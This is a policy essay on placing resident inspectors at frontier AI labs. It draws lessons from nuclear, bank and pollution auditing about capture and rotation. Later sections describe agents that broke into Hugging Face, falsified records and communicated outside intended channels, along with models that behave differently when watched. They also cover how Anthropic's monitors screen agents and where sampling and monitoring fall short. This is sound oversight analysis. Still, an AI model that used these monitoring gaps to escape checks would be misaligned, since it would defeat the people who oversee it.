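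ARI's blueprint comes closest to the resident-regulator model. It calls for a dedicated federal team to examine each developer's safety practices, modeled on the Fed's standing supervision of the largest banks. The government would do all the examining at first, and private verifiers could join once there were enough qualified ones. Eventually, the government would assign one verifier for each type of risk and the lab would choose another. Only the government could judge whether a lab's framework was good enough.

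### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses after winning them on November 3.

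Rep. Trahan is already rewriting the bill. The original would have barred states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers, a clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). On November 19 she released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on.

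Support for outside audits is wider than support for the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI backs the audits but has not endorsed the whole act. That is a fairly easy position for a company that already hosts evaluators it selected.

The Senate draft is in more doubt. John Thune and Ted Cruz, two of the three senators Reuters named as discussing it, are Republicans who will lose control of the Senate's agenda. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. States may well act first,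 since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments.

### A nuclear rule rewritten for an AI lab

None of these proposals contains anything as short and strong as 10 CFR 50.70 and 50.9. A version for AI labs might read as follows, with the terms it would have to define listed after each clause.

1. *A covered developer shall let the agency inspect its records, premises, activities and frontier models, including models still in training.* The rule has to define "covered developer" and "frontier model", and the FRONTIER Act's thresholds would do for a start. "Premises" is harder, because a lab may train its models on computers that belong to someone else.
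2. *On request, the developer shall provide a private, rent-free office, with the devices and accounts an inspector needs.* The nuclear rule protects the inspector from being seen or overheard. In a lab, the company could learn more from a log of the inspector's searches than by listening at the door. The rule would have to define privacy so that it covers the account as well as the room, perhaps by letting only a few security staff read the logs.
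3. *Inspectors shall have immediate unfettered access, equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have identified themselves and met the same security rules.* "Regular employee" is the difficult term, since one engineer may see the training code and another only the sales figures. A workable definition would be the employees who train, test or monitor the model in question. The rule should also state whether access includes internal chat, and whether inspectors may copy a model or only query it. "Immediate" needs a number of hours, given that one power company thought waiting for an escort was compatible with it.
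4. *Nobody shall announce an inspector's presence unless the inspector asks.* At a plant, this stops a guard from phoning the control room. In a lab, software may show everyone who has opened a document or joined a channel, so "announce" has to include automatic notices. The clause should cover AI systems as well as people. A model that can read the company's messages might learn that an inspector is watching it and behave differently.
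5. *Information the developer gives the agency, and records the rules require it to keep, shall be complete and accurate in all material respects.* "Material" usually means capable of influencing the agency's decision. The larger task is to list the records, such as training logs, the rewards used in training, failed tests and periods when a monitor was off. Without a list, a lab could comply by keeping very little. The rule should also make the company answerable for records that its AI systems write.
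6. *The developer shall notify the agency within two working days of information with significant implications for public safety.* Under the nuclear rule, a company breaks this duty only if it has itself identified the information as significant, which rewards a company for not thinking too hard about what it knows. The FRONTIER Act's test for incidents is better in this respect, because its 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief. A lab's rule could use that test and define "significant" to include near misses. Boeing's simulator result from 2012, for example, was not an accident, and the FAA needed to hear about it.

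## Capture, rotation and tenure limits

A rule that gives inspectors access to all of a company's logs could still fail, because inspectors who spend long enough on site might come to interpret the logs the way the company does. Agencies try to prevent this kind of capture mainly through rotation limits and cooling-off periods. Most of the evidence on whether capture happens, and whether these rules help, comes from banking.

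### The New York Fed

In the late spring of 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, invited David Beim to study systemic risk, as Beim (2014) told the Senate. Beim had free access to the staff. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), a reprinted ProPublica article, his report described a culture of groupthink in which examiners were afraid to make mistakes or contradict their superiors, and managers watered down findings through consensus and layers of review.

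A footnote in Beim's report quoted a supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior Fed officers asked Beim to remove the quotation and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). This is one person's impression, but if it is right, a five-year limit on assignments comes far too late to prevent capture. Beim's wider findings also concern how the Fed treated its own examiners. A manager at headquarters can soften a finding without ever having worked inside the bank.

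Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed as an examiner in October 2011 and worked on its team at Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her seven months later. She sued, claiming that her superiors had pressed her to change her conclusion that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and had fired her when she would not. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and public radio reporters published extracts in September 2014 and argued that the culture Beim described had not changed. The New York Fed strongly denied this, according to CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014), and said it had dismissed her for her performance.

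No court decided who was right. A federal judge threw out the case in 2014 because the whistleblower law she relied on protects people who report violations of laws or regulations, and the Fed's standard for conflict policies was only guidance. An appeals court agreed. The recordings are unusual evidence, but they cover one team for a few months, and the person who made them was in a dispute with her employer. Other former employees complained about the examiners at JPMorgan, according to the opening statement in *Senate Hearing 113-570*.

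### GAO's two reviews

GAO reviewed the Federal Reserve in 2017 and the OCC in 2019. The 2017 review listed five conditions that make capture more likely: the regulator depends on the firm for information, staff move between the two, the two share a culture, the firm's fees fund the regulator, and politicians press the regulator on the firm's behalf. A resident regulator is exposed to the first three almost by definition.

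GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) gives more concrete evidence on the OCC. GAO interviewed 69 people who supervised large banks and looked closely at three examinations. Teams did not have to record the internal discussions that led to important decisions, such as whether to issue an MRA. They also had to delete drafts of key documents, so if a manager talked a team out of a finding, nobody could later see that the finding had existed.

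The OCC did not check its own data on conflicts of interest when it assigned examiners to a bank, and instead relied on employees to report conflicts themselves. The Fed's software alerted schedulers to conflicts. The OCC judged its risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated.

GAO looked for weaknesses that would let capture at the OCC go unnoticed, which an auditor can check. It did not show that any bank had captured the agency. The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations and disagreed with five. By GAO's count, it has since carried out seven, and examiners must now write down why a proposed MRA did not reach the bank. The check for conflicts was still unfinished in October 2024. The OCC also refuses to track its examiners' informal recommendations, which banks are free to ignore. A team that wanted to go easy on a bank could use these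 recommendations in place of MRAs.

### Two studies of bank examiners

A federal agency and the state's banking department take turns examining many smaller state-chartered banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this alternation as something close to an experiment. The schedule is fixed in advance, so both regulators examine the same bank in succession for reasons unrelated to its condition.

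Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly offset these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and larger capital buffers under federal examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they received in the financial crisis.

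The study tested whether state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at local banks, and found no support for this. Their leniency was associated with the weight they gave to the local economy and, to some extent, with their smaller resources. This could be capture by a region instead of a firm, or an honest disagreement about what a bank examiner is for. In either case, a cooling-off period would not change the leniency.

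Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large sample of public résumés from people who had worked for federal and state banking regulators. They compared moves in and out of those jobs with the number of enforcement actions in each state. Examiners left for the private sector more often when enforcement was intense, whereas they should have left mostly when it was mild if banks were rewarding leniency with jobs.

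The paper's explanation is that banks hire people who know the rules, and that this knowledge is worth most when regulators are strict. An examiner who hopes for a bank job therefore has a reason to be demanding, or at least to want complicated rules. Moves into regulatory jobs also rose more than moves out in strict periods, so the agencies were growing. However, statewide totals would not reveal an examiner who did one bank a favor. The study also found that regulators lose more people in booms, when banks tend to take the risks that hurt them later.

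Some evidence points the other way. Federal officials whose basic pay is above a threshold ($164,004 in January 2018) may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found salaries bunched just below that threshold, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent dealings with well-paying industries. Apparently some regulators give up pay to protect their value to a future employer. These regulators also issued fewer rules, and less costly ones. So future jobs do influence regulators, though evidence from bank enforcement suggests they don't simply make examiners lenient.

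### The rules on tenure and later jobs

| Inspector | Longest assignment | How the limit arose | Jobs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear residents | Seven years at one site, with no limit on total years as a resident | Three years at first, five from 1981, seven phased in from fiscal 1998 | May work for the plant's owner, but may not represent it before the NRC on specific matters they handled |
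| Bank examiners, OCC | Lead examiner five years at one bank, team leaders ten years in one post | Agency policy, no limit in statute | Senior examiners may not take pay from the bank for a year (12 USC 1820(k)) |
| Bank examiners, Fed and FDIC | Five years for the official in charge at the Fed. The FDIC rotates lead examiners but not all case managers | Agency policy. GAO has pressed the FDIC since 2024 | Same one-year ban |
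| Meat inspectors | FSIS rotates assignments, with no maximum in the statute | The statute punishes bribes and gifts and does not mention tenure | General federal limits on representing a company |
| IAEA inspectors | Professional staff normally leave the agency after about seven years | The IAEA's founding statute calls for a small permanent staff | Must keep industrial secrets, but no general ban on jobs |

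The NRC limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant, while the IAEA normally limits an inspector to seven years at the agency. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* sets no limit on the number of sites or total years, so a resident can move from plant to plant for a whole career. When an IAEA inspector leaves, the agency loses their experience along with any attachment they had to the plants. Neither the NRC's rules nor the general federal ones stop a resident from taking a job at a plant they inspected.

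The OCC's limit for team leaders is weaker than it looks, because the OCC counts a change of subject at the same bank as a rotation. A team leader who has covered loans at a bank for ten years can spend the next ten covering asset management there. The deputy comptrollers above them, who each oversee several large banks, have no limit, although they had served about three and a half years on average when GAO asked.

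Congress passed the pay ban in 2004 after a scandal at Riggs Bank, which had handled money for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs had gone to work for the bank in 2002. Under the ban, a senior examiner who was responsible for a bank for two or more of their last twelve months at the agency cannot accept pay from it as an employee or consultant for a year after leaving the agency. Penalties include a fine and removal from the bank. The ban applies to very few people, and an examiner can avoid it by moving to another assignment almost a year before leaving.

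More junior examiners can immediately join a bank they have examined, so the OCC relies on checking their work. From 2015 through 2017, 610 employees left for reasons other than retirement, and 86 filed the form the agency requires of anyone joining a bank or similar company. Of those 86, 59 had heard of the job through personal connections or from the bank itself. If a departing examiner had recently examined the new employer, a colleague was supposed to review the examiner's files for signs of favoritism. The OCC did 16 of these reviews and skipped three others that it apparently should have done. One of the 16 led to a referral to the Treasury's inspector general. That low rate may understate favoritism, because the reviewer could read only documents that the examiner had chosen to write and that the OCC had not told the team to delete.

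Besides showing favoritism, former examiners may use their contacts to get confidential information. After moving from the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs in 2014, the examiner Rohit Bansal obtained confidential Fed documents from a former colleague. Goldman paid about $86 million to New York State and the Fed over the leak. Temporary limits on where officials can work next do little to prevent this, since their contacts usually last more than a year.

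### What rotation costs

The nuclear limit has long been disputed. In 1980 the NRC told Congress that it would keep residents objective by choosing mature inspectors, limiting them to three years at a site and eventually posting at least two people to each plant. Mortgage rates were then very high, and inspectors who had to sell one house and buy another lost about $7,700 on average, by the NRC's estimate, and many quit. In 1981 the agency extended the limit to five years and raised the residents' pay. Two years later GAO advised it to drop compulsory moves and find another way to protect objectivity, while keeping the right to relocate individual inspectors.

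The change to seven years also began as a way to save money. In *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, Callan (1997) reports that the NRC decided to suspend its five-year limit for two years, which would save $1.75 million, and to treat the suspension as a trial of longer tours. Callan, the agency's top staff official, believed the five-year limit had helped keep residents objective and given the agency a "fresh 'set of eyes'", but he offered no measurement of either.

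His figures on the residents suggest that the limit seldom applied:

| | April 1994 | November 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents: average years so far at current site | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| Senior residents: average years so far at current site | 2.33 | 2.13 |
| Residents and senior residents leaving the program in the fiscal year | 19 (11%) | 39 (22%) |

These averages include tours still under way. Completed tours were longer, but probably no more than twice as long, which is still under five years. Inspectors were leaving through promotion, transfer or resignation before the rule required them to. Seventeen of the 39 who left in fiscal 1997 quit the NRC or retired, and the agency had to fill some posts with people who had not finished their training.

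A tenure limit is a bigger drawback when a plant takes longer to learn. If learning it takes a year, a resident spends a third of a three-year tour doing so, a fifth of a five-year tour and a seventh of a seven-year tour. Each extension therefore brings a smaller gain, while the risk of the resident growing too comfortable presumably does not shrink. Two residents at one plant can stagger their tours so that one always knows it well.

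A good handover also reduces the loss. For fuel plants, the NRC normally has the incoming resident work alongside the outgoing one for about three months. Since March 2025, the NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) has set out a process for passing on what a new reactor resident needs to know, including workers' complaints. But some of the most useful knowledge is a sense that small faults are becoming more frequent, and under the NRC's objectivity rules, managers are supposed to make sure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. This protects companies from inspectors who build a case out of trivia, but it also means that a resident's sense that a plant is declining may not be passed on to the next resident.

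Banking offers stronger evidence that lost knowledge matters. For example, thrifts took more risks after their supervisory office moved away from Little Rock and most of its supervisors stayed behind. There is little comparable evidence for the benefit of tenure limits. No study seems to have compared short and long limits for resident inspectors at otherwise similar sites.

### Evidence from company auditors

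The closest substitute comes from accounting, where an outside firm audits a listed company's accounts and one partner leads the work. Since the reforms that followed Enron, American law has required the lead partner to move off the client after five years, though the firm can stay.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used Chinese data on the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the successor's first year. The successor may simply have noticed problems by looking at the accounts afresh, but the departing partner was probably more careful because someone else was about to read the files. A rotation limit may therefore improve scrutiny even before anyone moves.

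American data are less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used records from the body that inspects audit firms. On average, they found no decline in quality as a partner's tenure lengthened, and little sign of a fresh look after rotation. Partners worked more hours when they were new to a client, so learning the client takes extra work. Audit firms seemed to plan ahead to avoid disruption, which may be why quality did not fall after rotation.

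Auditors differ from resident regulators because the client still pays the same firm after the partner changes, so the new partner faces the same commercial pressure. Rotation might do more for an inspector whose only problem is familiarity. Still, these studies give no reason to expect a large benefit, and they suggest that a limit of five to seven years with a proper overlap does little harm.

### Who pays the inspector

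The best experiment on auditors' independence changed how auditors were paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's environmental regulator. The factories had always chosen and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the regulator, that changed this for about half of 473 factories, picked at random.

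For the chosen factories, the researchers changed several things together:

1. They assigned an auditor at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent technicians went back to some factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

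The repeat measurements also covered the other factories. Auditors there reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than from more honest auditors. Factories under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

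This is strong evidence that an auditor hired by the firm can be close to useless, and that the same auditor can do the job properly on different terms. It does not show which change mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Central payment without repeat measurements might have produced lazy audits instead of dishonest ones. Repeat measurements also work well for smoke, which a second technician can sample a few weeks later, but an examiner's judgment that a bank's managers are too optimistic is hard to repeat.

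The firm neither picks government residents nor sets their pay, so they already have much of the protection the experiment introduced. Boeing, by contrast, picked its unit members and set their pay. Embedded evaluators at AI labs need the lab's consent to return, even if they take no fee.

Fees can still compromise the agency itself if it depends on a few firms for revenue. The Office of Thrift Supervision got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from Washington Mutual, which it supervised until the bank collapsed in 2008. Thrifts could also switch regulators by changing their charter. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. A regulator funded by fees from five or six AI labs would depend on each of them even more, unless the law fixed the fees and gave the labs no choice of regulator.

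### Remedies that do not move anyone

A second agency can catch problems that a captured one lets pass. The alternating bank examinations are good evidence of this, because federal examiners repeatedly lowered ratings that state examiners had left unchanged. This safeguard works less well when agencies don't share their doubts with each other, as happened with JPMorgan's investment office.

Reviews across firms also help. An examiner who has accepted a bank's reasons for holding little cash may reconsider on learning that its competitors manage to hold more. At the Fed, the team assigned to a bank only proposes its rating, according to GAO. A committee that includes senior officials from Washington and several Reserve Banks approves it, so a bank that has won over its own examiners still has to satisfy officials it seldom meets.

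This remedy conflicts with Beim's complaint that managers at the New York Fed used layers of review to water findings down. A review committee can correct a lenient team, but it can also weaken a tough team's findings, and outsiders need a written record to tell which happened. If the record includes the team's original finding and the reasons for changing it, a later auditor can see who weakened it. For that reason, the OCC's new requirement to explain dropped MRAs may matter more than its rotation policy.

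The most direct alternative to residence is to move examiners out of the building, as the New York Fed did. The OCC planned something similar for its large banks, but Joseph Otting, who became Comptroller in late 2017, canceled the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. The FDIC's experience suggests that distance offers little protection. Its case managers, who have a large say in decisions about a bank, are not always on site. Yet examiners told GAO about informal meetings with banks that seemed improper, and about managers who overrode their assessments without adequate support, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. In 2026 GAO was still urging the FDIC to rotate supervisory staff. The studies of closed OCC offices also weigh against distance, since banks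 took more risks once their examiners were farther away.

The NRC leaves its residents at their sites and tries to keep them objective there. Each must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers visit, walk through the plant with the inspectors and record in each inspector's annual review whether he or she has stayed objective, which the agency defines as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism". Managers also ask the company what it thinks of the inspectors. This lets companies report bullying, but it also gives inspectors some reason to be agreeable to the plant manager. The NRC tells its managers to check companies' complaints before acting on them.

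Outsiders can also review the regulator. In 2013 the OCC invited international experts to assess how it supervised large banks, and in December 2016 it announced that it had addressed all their recommendations. GAO's auditors, who had started work in April 2016, found that examination teams still had to delete their drafts.

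## Whether residents fit work done in code and the cloud

Long tours and careful handovers preserve what inspectors learn on site, so they are worthwhile only if inspectors can learn something there. In the older industries, resident inspection has worked best under five conditions.

Resident inspection fits best when the hazard is in one place, there are few enough sites to staff, and inspectors can observe the danger. Clinton's reactor cannot move, but a bank's dangers are in its files, and the New York Fed moved its teams out once they could read those files from their own offices. The NRC covers its sites with about 150 residents, while FSIS covers far more plants only by giving most of its inspectors a much narrower job. Soviet monitors could measure a truck, but meat inspectors cannot see *Salmonella*, and insulation hid the damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

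The inspector also needs an agreed standard. At Magna, the standard was a length in meters. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had no standard that definite, and they noticed the same flaw three years in a row without issuing a finding. Finally, someone needs the power to stop the work. Meat inspectors have that power, but the safety board at weapons sites does not.

| Condition | Does a frontier lab meet it? |
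|---|---|
| The hazard is in one place | Mostly not. A model is a file, and labs run their models in many data centers |
| There are few sites | Yes, counting companies instead of buildings |
| An inspector can observe the danger | Partly. Labs keep detailed records, but far too many for people to read |
| There is an agreed standard | No |
| Somebody can stop the work | Partly. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable a released model in 2026, but no outside inspector has the power to halt a training run |

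### The case for watching the company

Residents would be affordable because so few companies work at the frontier. Bennett counts three to six in the United States, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten. Twenty inspectors at each of six companies would be 120 people, fewer than the NRC has at its sites.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers instead of particular models, because models change too fast. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which does better the longer it works on a problem, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A company's budget changes more slowly, so Ball and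 Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

They compare AI developers to banks. Little that a drug company does after shipping a pill can make that pill more dangerous, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight through a failure in its own procedures. An AI developer can do the same by guarding a powerful algorithm badly, hiring a saboteur or quietly abolishing an internal safety check. Testing a finished model would not reveal any of these problems, but somebody who knows the company well might notice them.

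In his summary for GovAI, Peter Wills expects supervisors also to learn about new capabilities before the public does and to monitor how developers themselves use AI tools. He would forbid companies to train models above some threshold of computing power unless they submit to supervision. His paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal outweighs the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal. Wills believes frontier labs meet these conditions. The third is the hardest to establish, because supervisors with full legal access may still not understand what they see.

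The AI policy writer Anton Leicht comes closer to proposing residents. He wants a few people permanently inside each lab, reading its Slack, sitting in its cafeteria, going through its logs and talking to executives, with a direct line to the government. But he would take them from private organizations such as METR because, he argues, the government lacks the expertise and its departments are still fighting over who controls AI policy. If a department built a team and then lost that fight, the team would be sidelined. He also objects to government officials taking part in a private company's daily work, a practice he associates with China.

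His other reason is rapport. Leicht predicts that a safety team would go quiet if a government expert joined its chat channel. That could well happen at first, but workers at nuclear plants do take complaints to the NRC's residents, partly because the law protects them from retaliation. Leicht admits that rapport is also how capture starts. He thinks evaluators could be tougher once the government required labs to admit them.

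For now he would rely on the White House telling labs informally what it wants, since he doubts Congress will act in time and doubts that labs preparing to sell shares will sue. Evaluators could get access quickly that way, but they could lose it just as quickly if the White House changed its mind.

### What a desk adds

Bennett supports close supervision but expects that AI supervisors, like bank supervisors, will not need a permanent desk at the company. He makes an exception for work on a model's internals, which he thinks supervisors should do at the company's offices so that no copy of the model leaves.

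That exception matters because inspectors are attractive targets for spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Bank regulators responded to a similar danger by agreeing to read banks' most sensitive documents on the premises. Giving inspectors a desk at a lab may therefore be more useful for protecting secrets than for noticing problems. An inspector who could search the company's chat from a government office would probably learn more than one who worked at the lab without that access.

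A resident would find even less to observe at the data centers. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent computers from cloud companies, and servers look the same whether they are training a model or storing photos. A resident there could check locks, visitor lists and cables, but would need the lab's records to learn what the machines are computing. Anyone with the right account can read those records from anywhere.

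People who could interpret those records are scarce. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a very good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Twenty engineers per lab would cost $20 million a year, or 2 percent of what a developer spends if it just meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. The industry could easily afford that, but Congress does not let civil servants earn so much. Wills hopes that some engineers will accept less for a chance to serve the public and make real decisions.

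It is also unclear what these experts would measure. The NRC can assign a broken pump a number and a color, but AI has no settled equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models outgrow the tests, that results come without stated uncertainty, and that certifying a system at one moment means little when it keeps changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's dangerous tendencies are hardest to pin down during training, when they are most likely to arise.

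Bennett draws the opposite lesson from this gap, arguing that if nobody can yet write good rules, a regulator needs people with the discretion to investigate and adapt. He is right that this would help a regulator learn, and a resident could help develop a standard by seeing what goes wrong. Enforcement is harder, because an inspector who thinks a training run is unsafe but cannot point to a limit it has crossed has to persuade engineers who know the model better.

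Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of individual models. Inspectors could check, for example, that a monitor was running all month and that someone followed up on its warnings, without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best evidence of what outsiders can do on site is the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

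They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that a model processes. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them.

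The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of it was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, wrote afterwards that their output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

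Another problem was that the team used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. This is like the NRC having to ask a plant's operators to summarize the evidence against them. METR found no case of Sol lying about what it read, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

Repeat visits helped the researchers a great deal, and a resident could ask follow-up questions on any day. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out gaps, and by its third visit OpenAI had supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the team already had. The researchers learned only on that visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

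OpenAI set the scope of METR's review, which left out OpenAI's own investigation and a later break-in to its systems. The records were incomplete, although METR estimates that it saw a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified a few entries as an experiment. METR found no case of agents erasing records afterwards but could not rule it out. An inspector at a nuclear plant may have to worry about dishonest managers, but not about equipment altering its own records.

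OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. The team's private report quoted over 100 excerpts of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public report to 30. METR judged that no important redaction went unmentioned. It also acknowledged that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A government resident with a legal right to be there would have much less reason to worry about this.

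The inquiry is good evidence that a small outside team can reconstruct a complicated incident within weeks if the company cooperates. It is weaker evidence that such a team could prevent one, because the team arrived more than two weeks after the attack and knew what to look for.

### Twenty inspectors and 30,000 agents

Anthropic has published enough about its own agents for a rough estimate of how much residents could catch as it happens. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If they ran around the clock, they did about 5 million hours of work a week.

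Anthropic checks its agents in two ways. An online monitor examines every action before it takes effect and blocks about one in 47,000. An offline system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, after which about 50 reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the offline system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, though the system may also cover agents outside the main platform.

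Suppose a regulator stations 20 inspectors at such a lab, with these assumptions:

1. Each inspector reads transcripts for 25 hours a week and spends the rest on interviews, meetings and reports.
2. A transcript takes 15 minutes on average, so most are far shorter than the ones METR had.
3. The lab produces 50 million transcripts a week, the low end of the range.
4. The inspectors choose transcripts at random and recognize misbehavior whenever they see it.

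The team would read 2,000 transcripts a week, or one in 25,000. Reading every transcript would take 500,000 inspectors. Random samples can still reveal a lot about common problems, because the chance of finding one depends on how many transcripts the team reads and how common the problem is, and hardly at all on the total number of transcripts.

| How common the misbehavior is | Cases a week | Chance of finding one in a week | Chance of finding one in a year |
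|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 2% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.2% | 10% |

Twenty inspectors could tell whether agents at the lab routinely cheat on their tasks, but they would probably miss a single serious incident. About 1,200 agents took part in the message board that METR studied. If each left one transcript among 50 million in a week, the inspectors would have about a 5 percent chance of picking any of those 1,200 transcripts. Their chance of catching the incident would be lower, because inspectors sometimes read a bad transcript and see nothing wrong.

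The team would do better to inspect the lab's monitors. It could spend 50 hours a week on the 50 cases that reach a human, one hour each. Another 250 hours would cover 1,000 of the flagged transcripts that the automated review had dismissed. If one in every 300 dismissed transcripts were a serious case, the team would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one each week. It could use the remaining 200 hours to plant fake misbehavior and see whether the monitors catch it.

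Planting tests is essential, because inspectors who read only flagged transcripts learn nothing about behavior that the monitors never flag. Anyone planting them would need permission to run agents on the lab's systems, which is more intrusive than reading files. The inspectors could use AI to read more transcripts, as METR did, but they would also need to check the AI's work, preferably with a model from a different company.

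### Looking for a gate

A lab has no single exit like the one at Magna, but much of its work does pass through a few narrow points.

Release approval is the most obvious gate. A company decides when to offer a model to the public, and the law could require a regulator's consent first. Google's proposal would have companies submit models up to 30 days before release. The government has already intervened around a release without such a rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its new model Fable 5, then lifted them after informal negotiations, as Thomas recounts. But approval at release comes too late to prevent dangers that arise in training and internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

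A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it would be hard to hide from an inspector who could read the log of the compute scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. If the lab rents its computers, the inspector may also be able to check the log against the cloud company's own record of what it supplied. But the log shows how much computing a job used and little about what the job did. A small model can be more capable than a larger one, as o1-mini was, so the size of a job is a poor guide to its danger. Copying a finished model onto other machines may not involve the scheduler at all.

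Anthropic's online monitor is the closest thing to the gate at Magna, since it screens each action on the platform before the action takes effect. An inspector could check every day that the monitor is on, that nobody has weakened it and that it stops planted attempts. But unlike the gate, the monitor has to judge each action, and the company can rewrite the monitor. It also covers only the traffic that passes through it, and the agents in July communicated through channels that OpenAI had not meant to provide.

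Each of these gates would make a resident's job more manageable, and a regulator could attach stop power to any of them. For example, a rule might prohibit a training run above a certain size from continuing while its monitors are off. Inspectors could enforce that rule without determining how dangerous the model is.

### A government resident or an industry examiner

The most prominent American proposal for overseeing AI labs in 2026 was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a Wall Street regulator that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had called for something similar days earlier.

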